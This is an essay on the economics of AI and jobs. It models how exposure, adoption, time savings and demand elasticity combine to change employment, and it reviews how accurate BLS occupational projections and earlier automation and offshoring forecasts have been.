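Adoption here means the share of the exposed work that people do with AI. If labor makes up a share s of the cost, the cost of a unit falls by s × d. Suppose that wages stay the same and companies pass the whole saving on to customers. The price then also falls by s × d, and customers buy e × s × d more, where e is the price elasticity of demand (the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent). Demand also grows by g for other reasons, such as a larger population. Employment rises with output and falls with the labor saved on each unit:

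change in employment ≈ g + e × s × d − d = g − d(1 − e × s)

This is a first-order approximation. It adds percentage changes where an exact calculation would multiply them, so it works only when d is small.

Take an invented occupation with an exposure of 0.9. People use AI for 40% of the exposed work, and it saves 30% of the time, so d is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 10.8%. Labor is 60% of the cost, and other growth in demand is 3%. The second row of the table halves the exposure and changes nothing else:

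| Exposure | Labor saved per unit (d) | Change in jobs if e = 0.5 | Change in jobs if e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.8% | −4.6% | +5.2% |
| 0.45 | 5.4% | −0.8% | +4.1% |

An occupation with a score of 0.9 shrinks in one case and grows in the other. In the last column, the more exposed occupation grows faster than the less exposed one. If an economy contains both kinds of occupation, exposure and growth can easily be uncorrelated, as the 2023 ratings and the BLS projections are.

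A lower price creates more jobs than AI eliminates only if e × s is greater than 1, where e is the price elasticity of demand and s is labor's share of the cost. When labor is 60% of the cost, e has to be above 1.67. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on the economics of exposure, gives the simpler rule that e must be greater than 1, which is correct when labor is the whole cost. In its example, ten workers who each make one calculator a day learn to make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, nine of the workers lose their jobs.

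The result also depends on how much of the saving companies pass on to customers. If they passed on only half and kept the rest as profit, the invented occupation would lose 1.3% of its jobs even with e at 2. And s should cover only the workers whose time AI saves. If paralegals were 10% of the cost of a legal case and AI saved time only for them, the price would hardly move, and the occupation would lose 5.6% of its jobs. Paralegal employment would be higher if AI also made the lawyers' work cheaper, because the price would fall further and bring in more cases.

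### Adoption and its delays

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely because they count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share of firms reaching 24.6% by early October 2026. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) charts the same survey by firm size and shows 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees.

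FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) has a much higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for AI in September 2026. But it uses data from the payments company Ramp, which doesn't cover all firms.

Firms' plans have predicted AI adoption over the next few months fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and adoption in June matched those plans (Federal Reserve, 2026). Longer trends are harder to follow because in November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its survey question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function.

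The formula needs the share of exposed work that people do with AI, and a count of firms or users can greatly overstate it. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives three figures for the second quarter of 2026, all from one national survey of workers:

| What the survey measures | Share |
|---|---|
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which generative AI helped | 6.3% |
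| Work hours that generative AI saved | 2.2% |

Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a full user in the first row but adds almost nothing to the second. For every 100 hours people worked, AI helped with 6.3 and saved another 2.2. Without AI, the assisted work would have taken 8.5 hours out of 102.2, or about 8%. If a third of all work is exposed and people use AI only for that third, adoption within it is about 25%.

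Adoption also varies among people who do the same work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that exposure scores explain only about half of the variation in AI use across workers. According to the St. Louis Fed's 2026 summary of the research, published under the same title, more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half.

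Even a company that has adopted AI may wait years for results. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. In another survey, Baslandze found that most companies were paying for subscriptions and making few larger investments, and that revenue was probably lagging behind productivity gains. An exposure score can therefore be correct about what AI can do years before any effect on jobs appears.

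### How much time AI saves

The same worker survey gives a rough estimate of the time saved on each assisted task. If the assisted work would have taken 8.5 hours and AI saved 2.2 of them, it cut the time by about 26%. That is close to the 30% in the invented example, but well below the 50% needed for a task to count as exposed in the 2023 ratings.

Experiments give similar results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which productivity usually rose by 20% to 60% in controlled studies and by 15% to 30% in most real workplaces. If the review measured output per hour, the workplace gains correspond to time savings of about 13% to 23%, because a worker who produces 30% more per hour needs 1/1.3, or about 77%, of the time for the same work.

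The survey figures depend on workers' own estimates. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming asked people who had used AI how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Some of that work, such as a summary that nobody would have spent an afternoon writing, would not have been done without AI. The hours "saved" on it don't reduce the labor a company needs. A worker may also spend the saved time on a longer break, which would leave the company's output and staffing unchanged.

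For the whole economy, then, d is probably no more than about 2% so far. With labor at 60% of the cost, a 2% value of d would reduce employment by about 1.5% if e were 0.5 and raise it by about 0.4% if e were 2. Effects this small are hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in demand, although they should be larger in the occupations that use AI most.

### How much demand responds

Demand response is the hardest input to measure. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), an OpenAI report, used a GPT-5.4 model to estimate it for more than 900 occupations. Given a description of each occupation's work, the model estimated how much more of that occupation's output people would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10%.

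The estimated elasticities were 0.3 to 0.45 for teachers, 0.7 for childcare workers and 0.8 for home health aides. Graphic designers and software developers had some of the highest, on a chart whose scale ends at 1.8. Richmond found almost no correlation between these elasticities and exposure, so an exposure score can't substitute for an estimate of demand.

Richmond calls the estimates rough indicators and says they largely agree with published research. The agreement is loose for teachers, because a Wisconsin study that Richmond cites found an elasticity of 0.72, about twice the model's figure. Even if the elasticities were right, few would be high enough for AI to add jobs by lowering prices. With labor at 60% of the cost and an elasticity of 1.8, e × s is 1.08, and the hypothetical 10.8% saving would add only 0.9% to employment. Richmond puts 12% of jobs in a category that could grow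 with AI, but that share would probably change a lot if the elasticities were somewhat lower.

Executives' expectations imply a weaker response. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected that over the next three years AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. If the extra output came from lower prices, e × s would be 0.8/1.4, or about 0.6, and employment rises only if it exceeds 1. A whole market could respond even less, since a single firm can also grow by taking customers from its rivals. But these are guesses, and employees in the same study expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

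People who expect AI to create jobs often cite the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines increased coal use. Fortune (2026) argues that coal use grew because cheap steam power opened up new uses, and questions whether there is unmet demand for cheaper legal memos and consulting slides. It also points out that cash machines didn't increase the number of bank tellers in the long run, and that accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew. BLS's projection for software developers depends on there being unmet demand for software.

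AI can affect demand through new products and services as well as through price. The companies in Baslandze's survey attributed their productivity gains mainly to innovation and higher demand. If AI helps a company offer something new, the extra sales belong in g, so g then depends partly on AI. A forecaster who took g from past trends would miss those sales.

### When tasks depend on one another

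The formula treats an occupation as a list of separate tasks and assumes that employers need less labor whenever AI saves time on one of them. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which every task has to go well. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, the value of a worker's output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together:

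output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose a job has five tasks that take equal time, and output is the product of the quality of each task. A worker does each task at a quality of 1, so output is 1. AI then takes over two of the tasks at the same quality, which gives the worker five-thirds as much time for each of the other three. If quality rises in proportion to time, output becomes (5/3)³, or about 4.6. A calculation that only subtracts the 40% of time saved would give an output per worker of about 1.7. Even if AI did its two tasks at half the worker's quality, output would rise by 16%.

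These gains are large because, in the model, twice the time produces twice the quality. A lawyer with two days to prepare for a negotiation probably doesn't do twice as well as one with one day. If quality rose only with the square root of time, output in the example would rise to 2.2 with equally good AI and fall to 0.54 with AI that is half as good.

If a lawyer spends the hours AI saves on the same client, the client gets better service and the firm needs as many lawyers as before. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans connects this to a May 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. Gans adds that lawyers might instead have less work to do, and that firms would then need fewer of them.

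AI adoption can also jump because tasks depend on each other. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that AI tends to do neighboring steps in a workflow, and that it is used less in jobs where the exposed steps are scattered. In their model, having AI do longer chains of steps becomes worthwhile only when its quality passes a certain level. A small improvement in AI could therefore shift a whole series of tasks to it at once, after years in which similar improvements had little effect.

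Exposure also matters less for employment when it falls on only a few of a job's tasks. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast software that files expense reports for professors with automatic telephone switching. Professors can spend the time they save on research and teaching, but automatic switching replaced nearly everything operators did and left them no other work in the job to move to.

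*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with US data from 2010 to 2023. The researchers used résumés to find out which applications each firm's AI developers were building, then matched those applications to the tasks in each occupation. Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers used variation in whether the universities where a firm usually recruits had started to produce more AI graduates, which the firm didn't choose at the time.

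A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure reduced its share of a firm's jobs by about 14.5% over five years. The share rose by about 7.5% with an equal increase in how concentrated that exposure was in particular tasks. Two occupations with the same average score can therefore have different prospects. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset the remaining losses in highly exposed occupations as a whole. Most of the data predates generative AI, which can help with a wider range of tasks, so exposure may now be less concentrated.

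### What the remaining tasks require

Autor and Thompson look at who is able to do the work that remains. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, start with two occupations that computers changed in similar ways between 1980 and 2018:

| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Average real hourly wage, 1980 | Average real hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
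| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Bookkeeping clerks and stock clerks both did a lot of routine work that software could take over. For bookkeeping clerks, the routine work was the simpler part of the job. The problem-solving that remained required more training, so fewer people qualified and wages rose. Stock clerks lost their more skilled tasks, such as checking prices, and kept the counting and shelving. More people could do that work, so employment rose and wages fell.

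Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They also found that occupations losing tasks overall tended to shrink, so the two effects can reinforce or offset each other. Neither shows up in an exposure score, which treats the loss of an easy task and a hard one alike. The formula also leaves out the effect of expertise, because it assumes employers can hire as many workers as they want at the same wage.

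Another explanation for the bookkeepers is that companies had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Autor and Thompson's model rules this out by assuming a demand elasticity above 1, though they acknowledge in a footnote that it is plausible. If this explanation is right, bookkeeping is an ordinary example of weak demand, and the higher wages of the bookkeepers who remained may partly reflect which workers kept their jobs.

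Employers can also change which tasks belong to a job. Gans describes a radiologist after AI has begun to read the images. The hospital could assign both monitoring the AI and consulting with other doctors to one job, or it could give the monitoring to a new specialist. In the second case, the number of radiologists might fall even though the total amount of human work stayed the same, because some of it would be done under another title.

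### When AI can do nearly all of the work

So far, demand has been able to create jobs because extra output requires extra people. This becomes less true as AI takes over more of the work. The table keeps e at 2 and labor's original share of the cost at 60%, leaves out other growth in demand, and compares the approximation with an exact calculation:

| Labor saved per unit (d) | Change in jobs, approximation | Change in jobs, exact |
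|---|---|---|
| 10.8% | +2.2% | +2.0% |
| 33% | +6.7% | +4.2% |
| 50% | +10% | +2% |
| 70% | +14% | −11% |
| 90% | +18% | −53% |

Employment rises until AI saves a third of the labor, and then it falls. The 40% of the cost that isn't labor doesn't change, so the price can't drop below 40% of its original level. This limits sales growth to 6.25-fold, while the labor needed per unit can fall almost to zero. Cheaper materials and equipment would allow further growth, but customers would probably respond less to each price cut once they had most of what they wanted. So even if the first 30% of automation created jobs, it would be wrong to expect the same from the next 60%.

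Growing companies may also give the new work to AI. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reports a simulation in which AI can fill whole jobs, including ones that companies have just created. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, and more jobs were lost through reduced hiring than through layoffs. With an elasticity of 4, unemployment rose by only 0.7 points. But 4 is more than twice the top of the scale on Richmond's chart, so the smaller rise is little reassurance for most occupations.

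The number of tasks in a job affects how long the job lasts. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) assumes that a job needs a person until AI can do all of its core tasks. Suppose every job has five core tasks and AI masters tasks in random order. When AI can do half of all tasks, 97% of jobs still need a person. The share falls to 41% when AI can do 90% of tasks, and it halves from about 10% to 5% as AI goes from 98% to 99%. Rising exposure would therefore eliminate few jobs for a long time, and a forecaster might reasonably conclude that it was harmless.

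Wages could follow a similar path. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any work a person can). In one example, wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks, and from about 83% they fall by 85%. The example assumes abundant capital and tasks that are hard to substitute for one another, and the turning point moves when those assumptions change.

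Some models of full automation predict neither low wages nor few jobs. Fortune (2026) describes Yale research in which companies use their limited computing power for the work that matters most to economic growth and leave less important work to people. Average wages rise, though labor's share of the economy shrinks. But people might work in very different occupations than before, so a projection could be right about total employment and badly wrong about most occupations.

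This is a problem for the assumption that technology will keep changing employment at its historical pace. BLS estimates its trends from decades in which machines left people plenty of work, and it can't use data from before a turning point to determine where that point is.

Recent evidence doesn't settle how close it might be. In Mouchel and colleagues' ratings, the number of workers who are highly exposed by the strict score has more than doubled since 2023, though better AI may not explain all of the increase. Hours saved at work have also grown quickly from a low base, rising in Bick and colleagues' series from 1.4% of work hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, with almost no increase in the last quarter. By mid-2035, they would reach about 7% if they kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or about 29% if they kept rising by the same proportion.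 Eighteen months of data is too little to tell which path is more likely, and AI that can handle longer chains of tasks could cause a sudden jump in either case.

Some occupations could reach the turning point long before the economy does. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* argues that companies have the strongest reason to automate jobs with few tasks, because replacing the last task saves the worker's whole wage. It expresses more concern about truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants have much higher exposure scores. A reader's comment below the essay adds that a job with twenty tasks may look secure until AI has learned nineteen of them elsewhere, leaving only one to automate.

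## How accurate official projections have been

BLS checks its projections after the target year has passed. Its latest check, the *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24, shows that occupations grew by 12.9% on average, about twice the 6.5% BLS had projected. BLS's projections of each occupation's share of all jobs were more accurate, but only slightly more accurate than assuming the shares would stay the same.

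### The 2014–24 projections against a naive model

BLS attributes the gap in average growth partly to the recoveries from the 2007–09 recession and the COVID-19 pandemic. For someone choosing between occupations, misjudging the total matters less than misjudging which occupations will do better than others. BLS therefore judges its occupational projections mainly by each occupation's share of employment.

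BLS tests its projections against a naive model, a deliberately simple rule, because all comparable projections draw on BLS's own and so aren't independent. BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* explains that the rule for occupations keeps each one's share of all jobs constant for ten years.

Suppose an occupation had 2.0% of all jobs in 2014, BLS projected 2.1% for 2024, and the actual share was 2.3%. BLS would have missed by 0.2 percentage points, and the naive model, which assumes the share stays at 2.0%, by 0.3. Across all detailed occupations, the actual misses for 2014–24 add up to 19.6 points for BLS and 21.1 for the naive model, so BLS's total error was about 7% smaller.

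The sum counts each misplaced job twice, once in the occupation that BLS made too large and once in the one it made too small. Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, use a dissimilarity index that corrects for this by taking half the sum:

D = ½ × (|f₁ − a₁| + |f₂ − a₂| + …)

where f is an occupation's projected share of jobs and a is its actual share. By this measure, BLS had 9.8% of jobs in the wrong occupation, compared with about 10.6% for the naive model. The difference is about 1.3 million jobs in an economy of roughly 170 million.

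BLS was also closer than the naive model for 475 detailed occupations, or 58%, while the naive model was closer for 345. An error about one industry affects every occupation in it, so luck can't be ruled out as confidently as it could be if the occupations were independent. The count also gives a narrow win the same weight as a large one.

BLS had a bigger advantage for the 22 major groups, where its errors summed to 9.6 points, 17% less than the naive model's 11.5. Its advantage was smaller in occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree. There, its errors were 6% smaller than the naive model's in 2014–24 and 2% smaller in 2012–22, but 3% larger in 2008–18, when BLS classified education somewhat differently.

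### Growth, decline and faster-than-average growth

BLS says that it correctly projected growth or decline for occupational groups "86 percent of the time" in 2014–24, which would be 19 of the 22 major groups. Only four groups shrank, so predicting growth for every group would have been right for 18 (82%), apparently just one fewer than BLS.

Even that one-group lead is uncertain. BLS reports that it projected declines for two groups. If both were among the four that shrank, BLS was right about 20 groups; if only one was, it was right about 18. No combination gives 19. BLS may have used slightly different data for the percentage and the counts, but it was at most two groups ahead of the rule.

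The industry projections show the same weakness more clearly. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* reports the right direction for 69% of major sectors, which matches 11 of the 16 it lists. Four of the five errors were manufacturing, utilities, information and the federal government, which BLS expected to shrink but which grew. Predicting growth for every sector would have avoided all four. When the whole economy grows faster than BLS expects, a sector with a small projected decline can easily grow instead.

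The table compares the last three rounds of projections that BLS has evaluated. The 2008–18 figures come from BLS, and the 2012–22 figures come from its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for that round.

| | 2008–18 | 2012–22 | 2014–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth, projected | 10.1% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Average growth, actual | 6.7% | 13.2% | 12.9% |
| Right direction | 78% of occupations | 77% of groups | 86% of groups |
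| Sum of errors in shares, BLS | 14.7 points | 17.1 points | 19.6 points |
| Sum of errors in shares, naive model | 15.8 points | 17.8 points | 21.1 points |
| Reduction in error | 7% | 4% | 7% |
| Occupations where BLS was closer | 413 of 737 | 432 of 748 | 475 of 820 |

BLS's gain over the naive model has stayed between 4% and 7%. This is a more consistent measure than the 78% and 86% figures, which don't show that BLS has improved, because one counts detailed occupations and the other counts groups.

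For 2008–18, BLS also reported that it correctly projected which occupations would grow faster than the whole economy 52% of the time. According to BLS's *Occupational Projections* (2020), this means that 52% of the occupations projected to grow faster than the projected average went on to grow faster than the actual average. A student who relied on a projection of above-average growth therefore had only about an even chance of getting it. It's hard to tell whether the projections were better than chance, because BLS doesn't give the percentage of all occupations that grew faster than average. If that was only 40%, then 52% would show some skill.

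The equivalent figure for 2012–22 was 67%, but this was also for groups. The 2014–24 evaluation instead uses growth bands centered on the projected average of 6.5%. It counts 14 groups as having above-average growth because they grew by more than 8.5%. A group that grew by 9% would be in that band even though it grew more slowly than the economy.

An older example shows how imprecise the growth categories can be. In the 1990–91 edition of its career guide, the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected six large occupations to grow about as fast as average between 1988 and 2000. General managers and janitors did. The number of retail salespeople grew more slowly, while the numbers of office clerks, truck drivers and cashiers grew faster. There were 3.07 million truck drivers in 2000, 11% more than projected.

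### How much BLS adds to past trends

A forecast that keeps every occupation's share constant is easy to beat, because many occupations grow or shrink for decades. Extending those trends would be a harder test, but BLS uses trend lines as its naive model for industries and not for occupations.

Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, compared the projections that BLS published in 1981 with actual employment growth. BLS had expected professional, technical and managerial jobs to account for 28% of employment growth between 1978 and 1990. By 1989 they had accounted for 52%. BLS had expected 34% of the growth to come from machine operatives, laborers, farm laborers and service workers, but they accounted for 9%.

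The largest error was for managers. BLS projected that their number would grow by 20.3%, but it grew by 56.7%, a difference of 3.4 million jobs. BLS also expected the number of operatives to rise by 14%, but it fell by 10%. Some of the other errors depend on which survey the projections are compared with. BLS underestimated professional jobs by 1.9 million compared with a survey of households, but its projection for professional and technical jobs combined matched a survey of employers. The error for managers was almost the same with either survey.

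Bishop and Carter blamed BLS's method. In 1981 BLS had only one round of employer survey data for most states and industries, so it couldn't measure trends in staffing patterns and mostly held them constant. Bishop and Carter instead took the rate at which each major group's share of employment had changed from 1972 to 1980 and extended it to 1989. Their average error was 6.5 percentage points of growth, about half of BLS's 13.2. A version that also allowed for the business cycle did worse, with an average error of 8.4 points.

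This comparison is somewhat unfair to BLS, whose projections started from 1978, two years before the trend method's. Assuming that every group grows at the same rate gives an average error of 20.9 points from a 1978 start but only 13.6 from a 1980 start, so BLS had the harder problem. Relative to those baselines, BLS reduced the error by 37% and the trend method reduced it by 52%. Extending trends still looks better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

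Stekler and Thomas evaluated the projections BLS made in 1989 for the year 2000. They compared these with two simple rules, one that assumed the latest figures would stay the same and another that assumed the change over the previous twelve years would repeat. In most cases, the BLS projections were about as accurate as the rules.

In a 2025 working paper, *How predictable is job destruction?*, Maxim Massenkoff, one of the economists who built Anthropic's observed exposure measure, studied a much longer record: BLS's occupational outlook reports, which began in 1946 as career advice for returning veterans. According to *Which jobs are future-proofed?*, a 2026 episode of NPR's podcast The Indicator from Planet Money, Massenkoff compared projections from the 1940s through the 1990s with later employment. Occupations with the most optimistic third of projections grew by 57% over two decades,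 and those with the most pessimistic third grew by 12%.

That is a large difference, equal to about 1.7 percentage points of growth a year. But even the pessimistic third grew on average, so a poor outlook was a better sign of slow growth than of disappearing jobs. (The podcast adds that BLS gets the direction right for almost 70% of occupational groups. This seems to be the 69% for industries.)

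Accounts of the study differ on how much credit BLS deserves for the result. On the podcast, Massenkoff said that past trends explained much of the forecasting power but that the handbook "wins out a little bit" in a direct comparison. In their March 2026 paper for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory wrote that the government's forecasts had "added little predictive value beyond linear extrapolation". The two statements differ mainly in emphasis, since both are consistent with a small improvement over extrapolating past trends, but neither gives the size of that improvement.

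One would also expect a small improvement because of how BLS worked. Bishop and Carter note that BLS made its projections of the early 1970s by extending past changes in occupational shares, and they describe the results as remarkably accurate. Comparing such a projection with past trends compares two versions of the same method. The 57% and 12% therefore show that occupational growth is fairly predictable over two decades, but they are weak evidence that BLS analysts can foresee changes that past trends don't indicate.

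### Whether BLS understates change

In 2010 BLS projected that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7% over the next decade, but it fell by almost half. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020) gives this and other examples from the same round of projections. BLS also underestimated the decline of statistical assistants and communications equipment operators, the growth of animal care workers and mathematical science workers, and the change in the number of photographic process workers.

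But Atalay picked these misses from a much larger set of occupations, and overall the projections accounted for about a quarter of the variation in growth between 2010 and 2019. Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, claims more generally that BLS usually gets the direction right but underestimates the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. In Heppner's most striking example, the number of data scientists grew by 553%, when BLS had projected 23%. Some of that growth may reflect reclassification, because data scientists became a separate occupation only in the 2018 revision of the SOC, and earlier surveys counted many of them under other titles.

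Projections should also vary less than outcomes for a statistical reason. Suppose BLS projects a 10% decline for each of ten occupations, then five lose 30% of their jobs and five gain 10%. The average change matches the projection, yet every occupation missed its projection by 20 points. If BLS could not have known which five would lose jobs, projecting more extreme changes would only have added error. Large misses show bias only if they tend to fall in the same direction.

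For computer and office work, they do. The naive model assumes no change in a group's share of jobs, so its error equals the actual change. Subtracting BLS's error gives the part of the change that BLS anticipated:

| Group and round | Actual change in share of jobs | BLS's error | Part that BLS anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support, 2008–18 | 3.06 points | 2.76 | 10% |
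| Office and administrative support, 2012–22 | 1.58 points | 1.13 | 28% |
| Office and administrative support, 2014–24 | 2.07 points | 1.44 | 30% |
| Computer and mathematical, 2008–18 | 0.58 points | 0.51 | 12% |
| Computer and mathematical, 2012–22 | 0.45 points | 0.28 | 38% |
| Computer and mathematical, 2014–24 | 0.62 points | 0.45 | 27% |

(The same errors could arise if BLS had overshot, but then it would have had to project shifts at least 60% larger than the real ones, which is very unlikely.)

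BLS beat the naive model for both computer and office work in all three rounds, so it had the direction right, but it anticipated less than two-fifths of the shift each time. All three rounds include 2014 to 2018, so they are closer to one long test than to three separate ones. Still, these two groups are among those with the highest AI exposure. If the pattern continued, computer work would gain share and office work would lose it, as BLS currently projects, but the shifts would be considerably larger than projected.

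BLS doesn't understate change for every occupation group. It missed the 2024 share of healthcare practitioners by 0.04 percentage points, after an actual change of 0.55, and the 2022 share of production workers by 0.06, after a change of 0.60. For managers, it probably had the direction wrong. In all three rounds, its error was slightly larger than the actual change in their share of jobs, which would happen if BLS had projected a small shift in the opposite direction. Managers were also its largest error in the 1980s, which suggests that BLS has long had trouble with this group. BLS also did worse than the naive model in all three rounds for healthcare support and for transportation and material moving.

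### Turning points

Extending trends works badly when a trend is about to change. Bishop and Carter's own method missed the slowdown in clerical employment in the 1980s, which they attribute to the personal computer. By 1980, the last year of data they used, businesses had bought only about 600,000 microcomputers, and the employment figures did not yet reflect the machines' effect on office work.

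BLS analysts missed the slowdown too. They projected that administrative support employment would grow by 23.6% between 1978 and 1990, but by 1989 it had grown by 18.4% and was about 800,000 jobs short. That error was modest compared with the error for managers, and clerical employment was still rising. A new technology can take so long to affect employment that a ten-year projection is only slightly wrong, even when it misses the start of a much longer decline.

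The early handbooks had similar trouble predicting employment for telegraph operators. In the 1940s BLS expected it to keep falling, but probably not steeply enough to cause heavy, lasting layoffs. The podcast treats this as a missed prediction. But BLS often foresaw changes in demand that had an obvious cause. It expected more work for archaeologists when highway construction was digging up artifacts, and less for barbers when men started wearing their hair longer in the 1970s.

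BLS can also miss turning points in a whole industry. It projected 4.8 million jobs in transportation and warehousing for 2024, but the industry had 6.7 million. It projected 924,000 jobs in mining, but there were 586,000. Such errors carry over into the projections for every occupation these industries employ, even if BLS gets the staffing patterns right.

### How BLS explains its errors

BLS does not try to anticipate recessions or booms, and it often blames the business cycle for its projection errors. It made the 2008–18 projections during a recession, while employment was still falling, and the recovery took unusually long. For 2012–22, it says the labor force grew faster and unemployment ended lower than projected.

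This is a reasonable defense of the errors in total employment, which have gone in both directions. It is less convincing for occupations' shares, which a recession changes only if it affects some occupations more than others. Bishop and Carter point out that blue-collar employment does fall relative to white-collar employment in a downturn, and in 2008–18 BLS did worse than the naive model for construction workers. But the business cycle doesn't explain why BLS underestimated the shift away from office work in all three rounds.

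Stekler and Thomas also warn against judging a projection by a single year. BLS's 1989 projection of the labor force in 2000 was off by only 0.2 million people, out of 140.9 million, because two mistakes canceled out. The Census Bureau had underestimated the population, and BLS had overestimated the share of people who would work or look for work. With the correct population, BLS's participation rates would have given an error of 3.8 million.

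An unusual target year can make a good projection look bad. BLS never evaluated its 2010–20 projections, because the pandemic had distorted employment in 2020. Atalay compared the projections with employment in 2019 instead.

BLS also points to changes in how it classifies occupations. The 2012–22 evaluation left out occupations that the 2018 SOC revision had split, merged or redefined. Because SOC revisions are partly meant to capture new occupations, that evaluation probably missed some of the fastest-changing work. For 2014–24, BLS included all occupations by converting the old codes to the new ones, though it had to estimate how some jobs divided between them. The wider coverage may explain part of the rise in BLS's total error from 17.1 to 19.6 points. The naive model's error also rose, from 17.8 to 21.1.

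The third defense is caution. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says it prefers historical relationships to adjustments that would be "highly speculative", and that its assumption about the pace of technological change has "generally proven strong".

The long record gives this caution some support, since past trends have predicted occupational growth about as well as anything else. But the same caution led BLS to repeatedly project too small a shift in computer and office work. The record also comes from decades in which technology changed at roughly its historical pace, so it can't show how well the projections would hold up if AI made it change much faster.

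BLS updates its projections every year, which helps only if the later ones are more accurate. Stekler and Thomas compared five projections of the labor force in 2000, made between 1986 and 1994. The projections missed by −1.5, 0.2, 1.5, 0.7 and −0.6 million people, so they did not improve steadily. The error in the participation rate did shrink, from 1.8 percentage points in the 1988 projection to 0.2 in the 1994 projection, but that was six years too late for a student who chose a career in 1988.

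## How well exposure scores have predicted job losses

Most occupations that researchers have labeled at risk have kept adding jobs. The clearest exception is among workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment in the occupations with the highest AI exposure scores has fallen since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Studies of workers of all ages, however, have found little or no effect.

### The offshoring scare

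In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of US jobs were at high risk of moving abroad. His method resembled a modern exposure score. He rated each occupation from 0 to 100 based on whether someone had to do the work in a particular place and whether doing it from a distance would lower its quality. Janitors scored low, while data entry workers and programmers scored near the top.

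*Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) compared Blinder's offshorability scores with about a decade of job growth in 414 occupations and found no relationship. According to a press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), of 26 occupations that Blinder had called highly offshorable, 15 added jobs and 11 lost them, for a combined loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs. Data entry shrank, for example, while the number of actuaries grew.

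Blinder had also argued that BLS should consider offshoring risk in its projections. Those projections would probably have become less accurate if BLS had lowered them in proportion to the scores.

However, Ozimek found that the share of people working from home had risen most in the occupations with the highest offshoring risk scores. Blinder had correctly identified work that people could do remotely, but many employers let their US staff do it at home. An AI exposure score could fail in the same way. It could identify the tasks that AI can do but not show how employers will respond.

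Ozimek's report promotes remote work and draws partly on data from Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, but its comparison with job growth uses Census Bureau data. Offshoring could still have eliminated jobs, since some of the growing occupations might have grown faster without it. *Alternative measures of offshorability*, which used a household survey, again classed about 25% of US jobs as offshorable. It found that offshorability had no systematic effect on wages or the chance of a layoff.

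### Occupations named as at risk from robots and AI

In a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics article, Handel looked at 27 occupations that well-known writings on automation had used as examples of vulnerable jobs. They accounted for about a fifth of US employment. Between 2008 and 2018 these occupations grew by 7.5%, slightly faster than total employment and close to the 7.8% that BLS had projected. The results for single occupations varied much more:

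| Occupation | Projected growth, 2008–18 | Actual growth, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| News analysts, reporters and journalists | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 12.9% | 8.9% |
| Fast food and counter workers | 13.7% | 29.7% |
| Customer service representatives | 17.7% | 32.0% |
| Interpreters and translators | 22.2% | 49.4% |
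| All the named occupations | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| All occupations | 10.1% | 6.6% |

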